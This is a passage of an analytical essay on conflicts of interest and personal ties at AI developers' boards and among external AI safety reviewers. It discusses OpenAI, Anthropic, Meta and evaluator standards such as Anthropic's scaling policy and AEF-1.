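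The researchers linked the difference partly to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and partly to their resources, and found no support for the idea that the supervisors were seeking jobs. These findings are consistent with cultural influence but don't demonstrate it, since a state official may protect local lending as a deliberate policy. There is good evidence that overseers' leniency varies with their position, but the evidence that social contact changes their outlook comes mostly from interviews, laboratory work and inferences from careers.

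IESBA's international code for auditors addresses part of the problem by restricting loans of staff to clients. The loans must be short, and the loaned staff may not take on management responsibilities. According to the code, safeguards are often unavailable if a firm becomes too closely aligned with management's views and interests. Evaluators embedded in AI developers work under similar conditions, though they judge the company's work instead of doing it. Alternating them with reviewers based elsewhere, as state and federal bank supervisors alternate, would at least show whether the two groups reach different conclusions about the same developer.

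## Personal ties on the boards of AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they formed their boards, so no stock exchange required them to test their directors' independence. Both grew out of a small circle of researchers and donors in San Francisco, some of whom lived together. Meta is a listed company, and a lawsuit against its directors produced an unusually detailed record of how a friendship affected the board's work.

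### A grant, a board seat and a shared house

In March 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory less than two years old, Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker that had made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities, recommended giving it $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

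The announcement ended by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Karnofsky would probably have passed the New York Stock Exchange's bright-line tests if they had applied. His housemates would have counted as immediate family, but they were researchers, not executive officers. The answer became less clear after Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and she joined OpenAI, where she and her brother both became vice-presidents. A listed company would then have had to decide whether either was an executive officer.

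The Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021.

### The arguments over the grant

Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It thought OpenAI might become extremely important if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted to help shape the laboratory's approach to safety before then. A director could raise safety questions every week, while an ordinary donor might see an annual report. Open Philanthropy also counted the "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier, which is similar to Adams and Ferreira's argument for friendly boards.

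Open Philanthropy disclosed ties to researchers but none to the people running OpenAI. A director who lives with two researchers may hear about a problem that managers haven't reported. But he would find it hard to judge the researchers' projects impartially, or to settle a dispute between them and the chief executive.

The decision to make the grant is harder to defend. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories largely from the views of its technical advisers, and it consulted its advisers again about the grant itself. At least two of them worked at OpenAI. Many people with no connection to OpenAI would have given the same advice, but Open Philanthropy did not specify whose advice it had relied on, so a reader could not tell how much of it came from OpenAI.

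Open Philanthropy also faced a self-review problem. It planned to ask after three years whether its involvement was making OpenAI better for safety, which would mean assessing the work of its own executive director.

Readers could raise these objections only because Open Philanthropy had published the relationships. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped publishing such disclosures a few months later, in August 2017, and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Privacy is a reasonable concern, since a disclosure can expose a partner who has no public role. But without disclosures, outsiders must trust the organization to deal with conflicts of interest.

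Open Philanthropy asks the staff who investigate grants to list family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update the list at least yearly. Its legal team then decides which conflicts require action.

### OpenAI's board before and after November 2023

OpenAI replaced most of its board after the directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The last two rows of the table use Coles and colleagues' measure of co-option, counted from 2019, when Altman became chief executive.

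| | Before the dismissal | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever | Sam Altman |
| Outside directors | Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |
| Joined after Altman became chief executive | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Co-option | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The three outside directors and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chair. Sutskever and Brockman were both co-founders of OpenAI, and Brockman had announced in 2019 that Sutskever officiated at his wedding ceremony in the company's office. Sutskever voted against Brockman despite their friendship. Within days, however, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the decision and joined the employees demanding that the board resign.

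Altman returned within five days. The outgoing directors negotiated with him and his allies over the new board, and the two sides agreed on Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the only existing director to stay. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Taylor and Summers then hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out.

The executive under investigation and the directors who had dismissed him therefore both had some say in who would commission the investigation, which is better than letting either side choose alone. Like Taylor and Summers, the two members of Oracle's special litigation committee had joined the board after the events in question, and the Delaware Court of Chancery made them prove their independence. Taylor and Summers faced no such test because OpenAI was a non-profit with no shareholders who could sue on its behalf.

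In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings, and Altman rejoined the board. WilmerHale attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see how hard the investigators pressed Altman.

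The large change in co-option may overstate Altman's influence over the new board, because the measure ignores who chose each director and he did not pick the board alone. The old board's dismissal of Altman fits Coles and colleagues' finding that directors who joined before the chief executive took office monitor more strictly, but one company's crisis is weak evidence for a general rule.

### The safety committee and the attorneys general

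OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he was helping to judge the safety of his own company's work. That September he left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI then described the committee as independent and gave it the power to delay a model's release.

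Outside officials became involved in 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions. Several of these conditions affect independence:

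- The safety committee belongs to the foundation and can stop the company from releasing a model.
- Kolter sits on the foundation's board. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, but he is not one of its directors.
- By late October 2026, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- When the company's directors decide about safety and security, they must consider only its mission and not shareholders' returns.

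The third condition allows a large overlap between the two boards. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company the foundation is supposed to hold to its mission, and that this has worried AI watchdog groups. A director who backs a product at the company may later have to review it for the foundation. The two foundation directors who are not on the company's board can object, but the others can outvote them.

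None of the conditions Delaware's attorney general listed when announcing the agreement covers friendship or family ties. Two close friends of the chief executive could satisfy the rule on separate directors if they did not sit on the company's board.

### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, are siblings, and both are directors. In May 2026, the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo listed five other directors: the investor Yasmin Razavi and four current or former executives of other companies, including Reed Hastings of Netflix.

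Neither sibling would count as independent under a stock exchange's tests, because both are executives. Their relationship matters most when the board has to judge one of them. If the board were considering whether to dismiss Dario Amodei and only he stepped aside, his sister would be one of six people voting. If she stepped aside too, three votes out of five would decide the matter. Ordinary company law doesn't automatically require her to step aside, so whether she does depends largely on the board's own practice.

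Anthropic's main check on its founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with the power to elect a majority of the board. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no shares, receive no part of the profits and are paid only for their service. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company". Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees for one-year terms after a long search and announced them in 2023.

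These arrangements deal well with financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so they don't stand to lose money by backing directors who might delay a profitable model. The protection is incomplete, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

Personal ties receive much less attention. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, had lived in the same house as Dario Amodei in 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's disclosure. Nothing in Anthropic's description of the Trust would have excluded him for this. Christiano was also one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, and sharing a house in 2017 doesn't show how close the two men were six years later. He left the Trust in 2024 to work for the US government. An auditing firm would have had to consider the tie before putting him on the audit team, and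 Anthropic could have done something similar with little effort.

The short terms help prevent long familiarity, but they also make a trustee who wants to stay depend on the support of fellow trustees every year. The company's role in selecting new trustees is another weakness, because the public cannot tell whether consulting the company is a formality or gives it an effective veto. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by publishing what its executives may ask for during the selection process and by keeping the Amodeis out of it.

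### What a public prospectus would add

Anthropic has prepared for a stock market listing, which would bring stricter disclosure rules. It submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026, but the filing was confidential (Fortune, 2026), so the public could not see any determinations of director independence or disclosures of family ties.

A company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. SEC rules require the prospectus to identify the company's independent directors and describe any family relationship, up to first cousins, between directors or executive officers, which would include the Amodeis' relationship.

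The company must also report dealings, including employment, worth more than $120,000 with an executive's immediate family. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, so the company would normally have to report his job if it pays more than that. The rule on family relationships does not cover trustees, who are neither directors nor executive officers. No SEC rule requires the company to disclose ties to friends or former housemates as such.

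### Marc Andreessen's messages to Mark Zuckerberg

In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg planned to give away 99% of his shares in Facebook, as Meta was then called, without giving up control. He had about 15% of the company's economic value and 54% of the votes. The company's lawyers suggested giving every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they held. Zuckerberg could then give away most of his wealth and keep his votes.

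The board formed a special committee of three directors to negotiate with Zuckerberg. Susan Desmond-Hellmann led it, and the other members were Erskine Bowles and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Zuckerberg had been getting advice from Andreessen since his early days in Silicon Valley. The magazine Financial Advisor reported that the two men's messages during the negotiations "depict a friendship".

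The Delaware Court of Chancery's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2020) describes those messages in detail. The court took the shareholder's account as true, as it must at an early stage. According to that account, Andreessen told Zuckerberg about at least 12 of the committee's meetings, including the questions its members planned to ask and how each of them felt. An hour before one board meeting, he assured Zuckerberg that the new share issue would go ahead.

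On a call with the committee on 5 March 2016, Zuckerberg argued for the right to take a long leave of absence without losing control. Andreessen, who was supposed to be negotiating against him, texted him during the call to warn him when an argument was failing. When one succeeded, he wrote, "NOW WE'RE COOKING WITH GAS." According to Tri-State Pension Fund's *Corrected Appellant's Opening Brief* (2021), Desmond-Hellmann later agreed that this looked like coaching. Facebook maintained that the committee's process had been thorough and fair, Financial Advisor reported.

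In Adams and Ferreira's model, a friendly board is valuable because the chief executive tells it more. Here, Zuckerberg instead learned what the committee would accept, while the committee apparently got no useful information from its member's friendship with him. The committee's lawyers raised the idea of paying the other shareholders and of holding a separate vote limited to those shareholders. Zuckerberg refused both, and the committee left them out of its demands. In the general vote, the other shareholders opposed the plan by about 1.5 billion votes to 453 million, but Zuckerberg's votes carried it.

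Shareholders sued, and in September 2017, five days before the trial, the board dropped the plan at Zuckerberg's request. Facebook had spent $21.8 million pursuing and defending it, and paid another $68.7 million in fees to the shareholders' lawyers.

As a result, no court has held a trial about the messages. A pension fund tried to recover Facebook's costs from the directors, but it first had to give the court reason to doubt that five of the nine board members could judge the claim impartially. The court assumed that Zuckerberg, Andreessen and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, could not. It found no good reason to doubt five of the others, including Bowles, and dismissed the case. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). A director's friendship can thus undermine a negotiation without giving shareholders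 a way to sue, if enough of the other directors appear independent.

The lower court called Desmond-Hellmann's independence a "comparatively close call" and left it undecided. The pension fund had pointed out that Zuckerberg donated to the university where she had been chancellor and to the Gates Foundation, which she ran. While she was negotiating with him, he had also asked her, as a friend, to comment on his announcement about giving away his shares. She later joined OpenAI's board. Hastings, whom the court considered independent of Zuckerberg, is now on Anthropic's board.

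People knew that Andreessen and Zuckerberg were close before the board chose the committee, but the other committee members apparently did not know that the two were privately discussing its meetings. A board could forbid such discussions without judging how close two people are, and a committee negotiating with or investigating a founder has little reason to allow them.

### Is a shared ideology a disqualifying tie?

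Critics of AI developers' boards often point to shared beliefs as well as friendships. Many of their complaints concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives priority to risks from AI. Open Philanthropy has long had close links with the movement, and so did some of the directors who dismissed Altman and some of Anthropic's first trustees. These critics argue that overseers who belong to the same movement as the executives cannot judge them impartially.

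The pension fund in the Facebook case made a similar argument, claiming that Hastings and another director, Peter Thiel, were biased because both thought founders should keep control of their companies. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster rejected this, reasoning that a director may sincerely and rationally believe that founder control is good for a company, even if others disagree. To show disloyalty, the fund would have had to allege that Thiel thought the plan would harm Facebook and supported it anyway "out of personal loyalty to Zuckerberg". Laster also saw no reason why donating to the same charitable fund should make Hastings feel obliged to Zuckerberg.

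The distinction between shared beliefs and friendship works well for AI developers in simple cases. Suppose a trustee and a chief executive both believe that careless development could be catastrophic, and the executive wants to release a model that the trustee considers unsafe. The shared belief gives the trustee a reason to object, while friendship would give the trustee a reason to keep quiet. A trustee who didn't care about the mission would also be poorly suited to defending it. At OpenAI, Altman had publicly endorsed concern about extreme risks from AI, but directors with links to the AI safety community still voted to dismiss him.

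Laster's test works less well when the shared belief is about the company itself. Some people think a careful developer must stay among the leaders, because otherwise less careful ones will take its place. An overseer who accepts this has a reason to excuse almost any release, since a delay could let a rival get ahead. The overseer may hold the view honestly and may never have met the executives. This is close to what Kwak called cultural capture, and Laster's test would not detect it, because any sincere and rational belief passes. That may be enough for deciding whether a director should face a lawsuit, but a safety overseer is there partly to catch sincere mistakes, so the standard for overseers should probably be higher.

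Members of a community also form ordinary personal ties. They meet at the same events, hire each other and sometimes share houses, as the 2017 disclosure shows. Asking people about these ties is more useful than asking about their ideology, because they can answer truthfully and someone else can check. A ban based on belief would be hard to enforce or limit. If concern about AI risk disqualified people, enthusiasm for rapid progress would have to as well, and few people who understand the field hold neither view.

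A developer can address shared assumptions by choosing overseers from different backgrounds, without declaring any of them unfit. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by adding Ben Bernanke to the Trust. He led the US Federal Reserve for eight years and made his career in economics, outside the circle of AI researchers and donors that the company came from.

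## What the rules for AI safety reviewers say about personal ties

External safety reviewers have no common code like the one for auditors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, outside evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and an uneven balance of power with the companies they assess. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent the evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be, and has published a report on it, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

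Much of the practical detail comes from rules that developers and reviewers have written for themselves. Most of these rules cover money and control. Anthropic's rule is unusual because it names specific personal ties.

### Anthropic's bar on close relationships

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

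Section 3.6.1 of the policy requires outside reviewers of these reports to have significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities. They also need incentives to be candid, so Anthropic should not choose a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with it. Reviewers must not have conflicts of interest involving Anthropic.

The last requirement includes a ban on "close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic", which the policy defines as family relationships, romantic relationships or shared living arrangements. The ban applies to everyone who conducts the review and everyone above them in their organization's reporting chain.

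If an analyst's sister works at Anthropic, the reviewing organization can give the job to another analyst. But if the organization's head has a sister there, nobody who reports to the head can do the review, because the rules also cover the reviewers' reporting chain. Stepping aside from the review might not solve this, since the head would still be their boss. Colleagues on other teams who play no part in the review can have any relationship with Anthropic's staff, and so can outside donors to the reviewing organization. It is less clear whether the organization's own board members count as part of the reporting chain.

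The bar covers ties to "anyone" at Anthropic, whatever their job, so a reviewer married to a receptionist there is as ineligible as one married to a senior executive. Anthropic doesn't explain whether "at Anthropic" includes contractors, outside directors or members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees' status could matter because they approve the choice of reviewers.

Wording like this would have prevented Holden Karnofsky from reviewing OpenAI in 2017 because he shared a house with two of its researchers, even though neither was an executive.

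### When Anthropic must have a review and who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic describes comprehensive outside review as something it will "work toward", and as an experiment, because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it. A full review is compulsory only when a Risk Report meets both of these conditions:

1. It covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic must conclude either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation.
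2. The public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions.

The chief executive, the board, the Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) can decide that a report meets the second condition. A report needs outside review only if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that has reached the threshold. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

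A reviewer's personal ties matter especially in the compulsory reviews. The public gets only a redacted version of the nearly complete report the reviewer sees, so outsiders can't check the reviewer's conclusions against the same evidence. The reviewer also has to judge whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days after the reviewer receives the report, which leaves little time to find a replacement if someone discovers a disqualifying tie halfway through.

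Anthropic has not changed its definition of a close personal relationship since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February, but it has changed several related rules.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ties barred | Family, romance, shared home | The same |
| Choice of reviewers | Anthropic chooses after consulting its board and the Trust | Anthropic consults its board and needs the Trust's approval |
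| Reviews at the Trust's request | No provision | Anthropic must carry them out |
| Several reviewers dividing a report | No provision | Allowed if at least one reviewer sees each section |

Anthropic gave the Trust its powers to approve reviewers and request reviews in version 3.2 of the policy, on 29 April. Until then, executives only had to consult the trustees before choosing a reviewer. Now the trustees, who hold no shares in the company, must approve the choice. The board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, so it could remove the approval power without the trustees' consent. The trustees' main protection against this is their separate power to elect most of the board.

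Allowing a company to divide a report among reviewers may also help with personal ties. Few organizations understand all of biological weapons, computer security and AI deception. A company that can use a different specialist for each subject has a better chance of finding reviewers with no relatives or partners on its staff.

Section 3.6.1 doesn't explain how Anthropic or the trustees would discover a tie. It includes no questionnaire and doesn't require anyone to publish what a reviewer has declared. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, so they could disclose their own ties. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, and this check could include how it chose reviewers. The bar on personal ties doesn't apply to that third party, or to the "trusted external parties" whose feedback Anthropic usually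 seeks on draft Risk Reports.

### Friends, former colleagues, mentors and funders

Anthropic introduces its definition with "i.e." and not "e.g.", so the three relationships are the whole definition and not a set of examples. It leaves out several ties that other organizations treat as relevant:

- **Friendship.** A reviewer may be the closest friend of the manager whose work is under review, provided they are not related, romantically involved or living together.
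- **Shared work.** Former colleagues can review each other, and the section has no look-back period for reviewers who used to work at Anthropic.
- **Mentorship.** A reviewer may owe a career to someone who now works at the developer.
- **Funding.** A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the definition does not cover a donor who supports the organization and also has a stake in the company.
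- **Past relationships.** The wording is in the present tense, so former spouses and former housemates are outside it.

Open Philanthropy's disclosure list for grant investigators covers most of these ties. But declaring a tie only starts a discussion about what to do, whereas Anthropic's rule excludes the person. Milder consequences make it easier to list more kinds of ties.

Anthropic could still reject a reviewer over a friendship. The three relationships define only the personal part of a minimum standard, and the broader requirement is that reviewers have no conflicts of interest. The trustees could reasonably decide that a close friendship with the head of a safety team is such a conflict. They could also decide that it isn't, since Anthropic left friends off its list. The trustees are in a similar position to a board applying the New York Stock Exchange's general test, except that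 they are judging an outsider rather than a colleague.

Friendship is probably the most serious of these omissions, because Bruynseels and Cardinaels' study of audit committees found that friendship, but not shared work, was associated with weaker oversight. The study was about company accounts, so it is only indirect evidence about safety reviews.

The main argument for Anthropic's short list is that marriages and shared addresses are easier to verify than friendships. A ban on friendships with anyone at the developer would also exclude almost everyone with good contacts in a small field. Suppose a field has 300 specialists, 100 of whom work for one developer, and an experienced reviewer has ten close friends among them. If those friends are spread at random, the reviewer has only about a 2% chance of being eligible. If the ban covered only friendships with the ten people responsible for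 the developer's safety evidence, that chance would be about 70%.

The numbers are invented, and real friendships cluster around employers and projects, but the example suggests that a rule on friendship would be workable if it considered the friend's job. Anthropic's present rule bars reviewers from a narrow set of relationships with a very broad group of people. The auditors' code, by contrast, includes friendship but concentrates on people with influence over the work.

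### What reviewers' own standards cover

Some reviewing organizations have drawn up a shared standard through the AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR describes as an industry group. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations of AI systems. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical blog post, quotes several of its provisions and describes others:

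- **Control.** The company that provides the AI system must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Employment.** A checklist question covers whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for that company or a direct competitor.
- **Equity.** The standard deals with shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. It also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in their organization.
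- **Disclosure.** Evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.

AEF-1 relies on disclosure for most individual conflicts. The employment question is in its disclosure section, and readers would learn of a "yes", but the evaluation could still go ahead. More people can do reviews under this approach than under Anthropic's bar, but readers have to estimate how much a tie affected the result, which people tend to do badly.

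The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for an extended time with access close to an employee's. For independence, it requires at minimum that the developer not own or govern the evaluating organization, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The letter also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest.

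All three minimum conditions concern organizations or money, so an embedded evaluator can meet them and still become friends with the company staff they work beside. The general duty to deal with conflicts could cover such a friendship, but only if someone recognized it as a conflict. The letter addresses the problem indirectly by asking developers to use several evaluating organizations and to let them report disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. A less attached evaluator might then point out that another has become too sympathetic.

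METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, it promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports on companies. The summary doesn't list particular relationships, and the details are in a separate policy.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. This goes further than AEF-1's test of control, because a donation can create goodwill without giving the donor any power. It doesn't exclude every donor with an interest in a developer, since outside investors may not be employees. METR also still depends on the companies for free access to their models, which it makes significant use of.

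Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates AI systems, generally charges its clients a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains how it tries to keep those payments from affecting its work. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone considered to have a financial interest in a company must step aside from evaluating it.

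Apollo applies this recusal to the individual, so other staff can keep working. The published norms do not mention family, friends, partners or former employers, but Apollo describes these norms as some details of an internal policy, which may contain more.

Anthropic bars organizations with a "financial interest" in the company but doesn't define the term, which leaves unclear how the rule applies to paid reviewers like Apollo. The term presumably doesn't cover an ordinary fee for the review, because then only volunteers and organizations with other funding could do the work. The requirement that a reviewer not depend entirely on AI developers seems intended to control fees. An organization that gets 90% of its income from developers and 10% from a foundation might satisfy it.

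### One reviewer under four sets of rules

A hypothetical reviewer tested models for an AI developer until fourteen months ago and sold her shares when she left. The developer wants her new employer, an outside organization, to review its latest risk report. The developer's safety chief is a close friend of hers, but they don't live together. She has also begun talks with the developer about a job.

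The table covers a case in which the developer has adopted Anthropic's wording, the review follows AEF-1, and her employer's rules match either METR's summary or Apollo's published norms.

| Fact about the reviewer | Anthropic's section 3.6.1 | AEF-1 | METR's summary | Apollo's published norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns no shares | Passes | Nothing to disclose | No conflict | No recusal |
| Left the developer fourteen months ago | Not specifically barred | Outside the employment question, but possibly a conflict to disclose | If it is a conflict, mitigate or disclose it | Not mentioned |
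| Close friend of the safety chief | Outside the definition of a close relationship | Possibly a conflict to disclose | If it is a conflict, mitigate or disclose it | Not mentioned |
| Discussing a job | Barred only if it counts as a financial interest or another conflict | Outside the employment question, but possibly a conflict to disclose | If it is a conflict, mitigate or disclose it | Recusal only if it counts as a financial interest |

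None of the four clearly stops her from doing the review. Under Anthropic's wording, a cautious trustee could reject her because of the general ban on conflicts of interest, and a lenient one could approve her because she owns no shares in the company and has no relatives, partner or housemate there. Under AEF-1, she might truthfully answer "no" to the employment question and never mention the job talks unless she considered them a conflict.

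METR's approach offers the public the most if the organization recognizes the problem, because it would then have to either address her ties, such as by moving her to another project, or disclose them in the report. Apollo's norms would give the clearest result if she had kept her shares, because she would have to step aside. They do not settle whether she would have to do so over a prospective salary. An offer that includes shares would look more like a financial interest than an early conversation about returning would.

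Anthropic's wording can produce odd results. It would bar her if she shared a flat with a junior recruiter from the developer, even one she hardly knew, but it does not bar her for being friends with the safety chief, who probably has far more at stake in the review. An auditor in her position would at least have to consult her firm about the friendship and report the job negotiations.

The facts also matter more in combination than separately, as the Delaware Supreme Court recognized in *Sanchez* when it considered a friendship and a job together. The reviewer may hesitate to criticize her friend, and her friend may help decide whether she gets the job. She may also have designed some of the tests she now has to assess. A checklist with a separate question for each tie can record all of this without anyone considering the ties together.

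The simplest solution would be for her to choose between the review and the job talks. If she stops the talks, her employer could limit her to the parts of the report that her friend is not responsible for and ask a colleague to check her old work. If that leaves her with little to do, someone else should take the review.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 presents evaluations as independent when they are not. To show how much AEF-1 could allow, he invents a brother and sister who start an AI company with an investment from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organization with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He writes a favourable evaluation and takes the job.

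According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The provisions he quotes support much of this claim. The brother works for only one organization at a time, and a sister is not a spouse or, normally, a dependant. The company does not control his organization, even though their father funds both. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts should still cover all of these ties, so the brother would break the standard if he did not disclose them. Anthropic's rule would be more effective here because it would disqualify him immediately for having a sister who works at the company.

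Bak-Coleman's best point is that the employment question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor, so it misses a reviewer who resigned last month, finished a consulting contract last week or expects to start work there next month. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".

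Rules elsewhere normally include a look-back period. He quotes the policy of *PNAS*, an American scientific journal, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The hypothetical reviewer's old job would still count under that policy and under two of the rules for company directors:

| Rule | Look-back period | How much longer her old job would count |
|---|---|---|
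| New York Stock Exchange, for directors | 3 years | 22 months |
| *PNAS*, for authors | 48 months | 34 months |
| UK Corporate Governance Code, for directors | 5 years | 46 months |
| AEF-1's employment question | None | It already doesn't count |

Copying a number from one of these rules would be a mistake, because they have different purposes. A scientist who declares an old employer can still publish, but a director who worked for the company too recently loses independent status. Adding a look-back period to a disclosure question has little downside, so AEF-1 could ask reviewers about the past three or four years and any current job talks without excluding anyone.

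Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard's test of control covers only the company under evaluation. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking that provision, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. A rival's influence would normally make an evaluation harsher, which is a less obvious danger than leniency but still makes the result unreliable. It could also make the evaluation more lenient if both companies wanted regulators to think their whole industry was safe.

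He compares this with the procedures of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with a tie to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. AI evaluators could similarly let someone with a tie explain how a developer's systems work but leave the conclusions to others. That would keep some of the knowledge that makes former employees valuable.

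Some of his other complaints are weaker. He notes that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while a well-known medical journals' policy is roughly one page, and that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI. That focus on AI may explain why the standard lacks a look-back period, but neither fact shows that a particular provision fails. He is more persuasive when he argues that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access, since no disclosure form removes the fear that a developer will end access after a harsh report. This concern applies even to METR, which takes no money from AI companies but relies on free access to their models.

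AEF-1's general duty to disclose "potential conflicts of interest" may not bring friendships to light. Similar catch-all wording failed to reveal James Craigie's hidden friendship at Church & Dwight, and even an honest evaluator may not think of a friendship as a conflict. In AEF-1's defence, a standard cannot list every relationship, and the general duty should lead an honest evaluator to mention a job negotiation or a sister at the company.

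Even a perfect checklist would mostly improve disclosure, and in the experiments on advisers and directors, disclosure did not reliably correct for bias. AEF-1 would therefore be stronger if some answers led to recusal, particularly when a reviewer is discussing a job with the company or has a close relative or friend in charge of the work under review.

### Registers and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues' proposals for frontier AI auditing include registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and limits on equity. An equity limit would not affect the hypothetical reviewer, who has no shares. She left the developer fourteen months ago, so a one-year cooling-off period would already have ended, but a two-year period would bar her from reviewing the developer for another ten months.

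A register would cover her friendship only if it asked about friends. An organization could keep the answers confidential, as many people would want, and publish only its decision and the type of tie involved. Whoever assigns reviewers could also use the register to see the friendship, the old job and the talks about a new one together before the review begins. Anthropic's trustees could ask for the same information before they approve a reviewer, since the current policy already lets them refuse.

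## Ties between AI safety reviewers and developers in practice

AI developers and the organizations that review them hire from the same small group of specialists, so a reviewer may be assessing a former employer or a possible future one. METR has published an unusual amount about how this affects its work. In 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, assessed four large developers together, and placed six of its staff inside Anthropic.

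### A small labour market

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the most detailed criticism, mapping the connections between AI companies, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman argues that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up organizations to evaluate those companies, and staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators.

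Bak-Coleman gives Rajiv Dattani and Page Hedley as examples. Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now runs Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman calls "ostensibly independent". Both men signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators. The letter lists Hedley under Guidelight and Dattani under the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which he co-founded.

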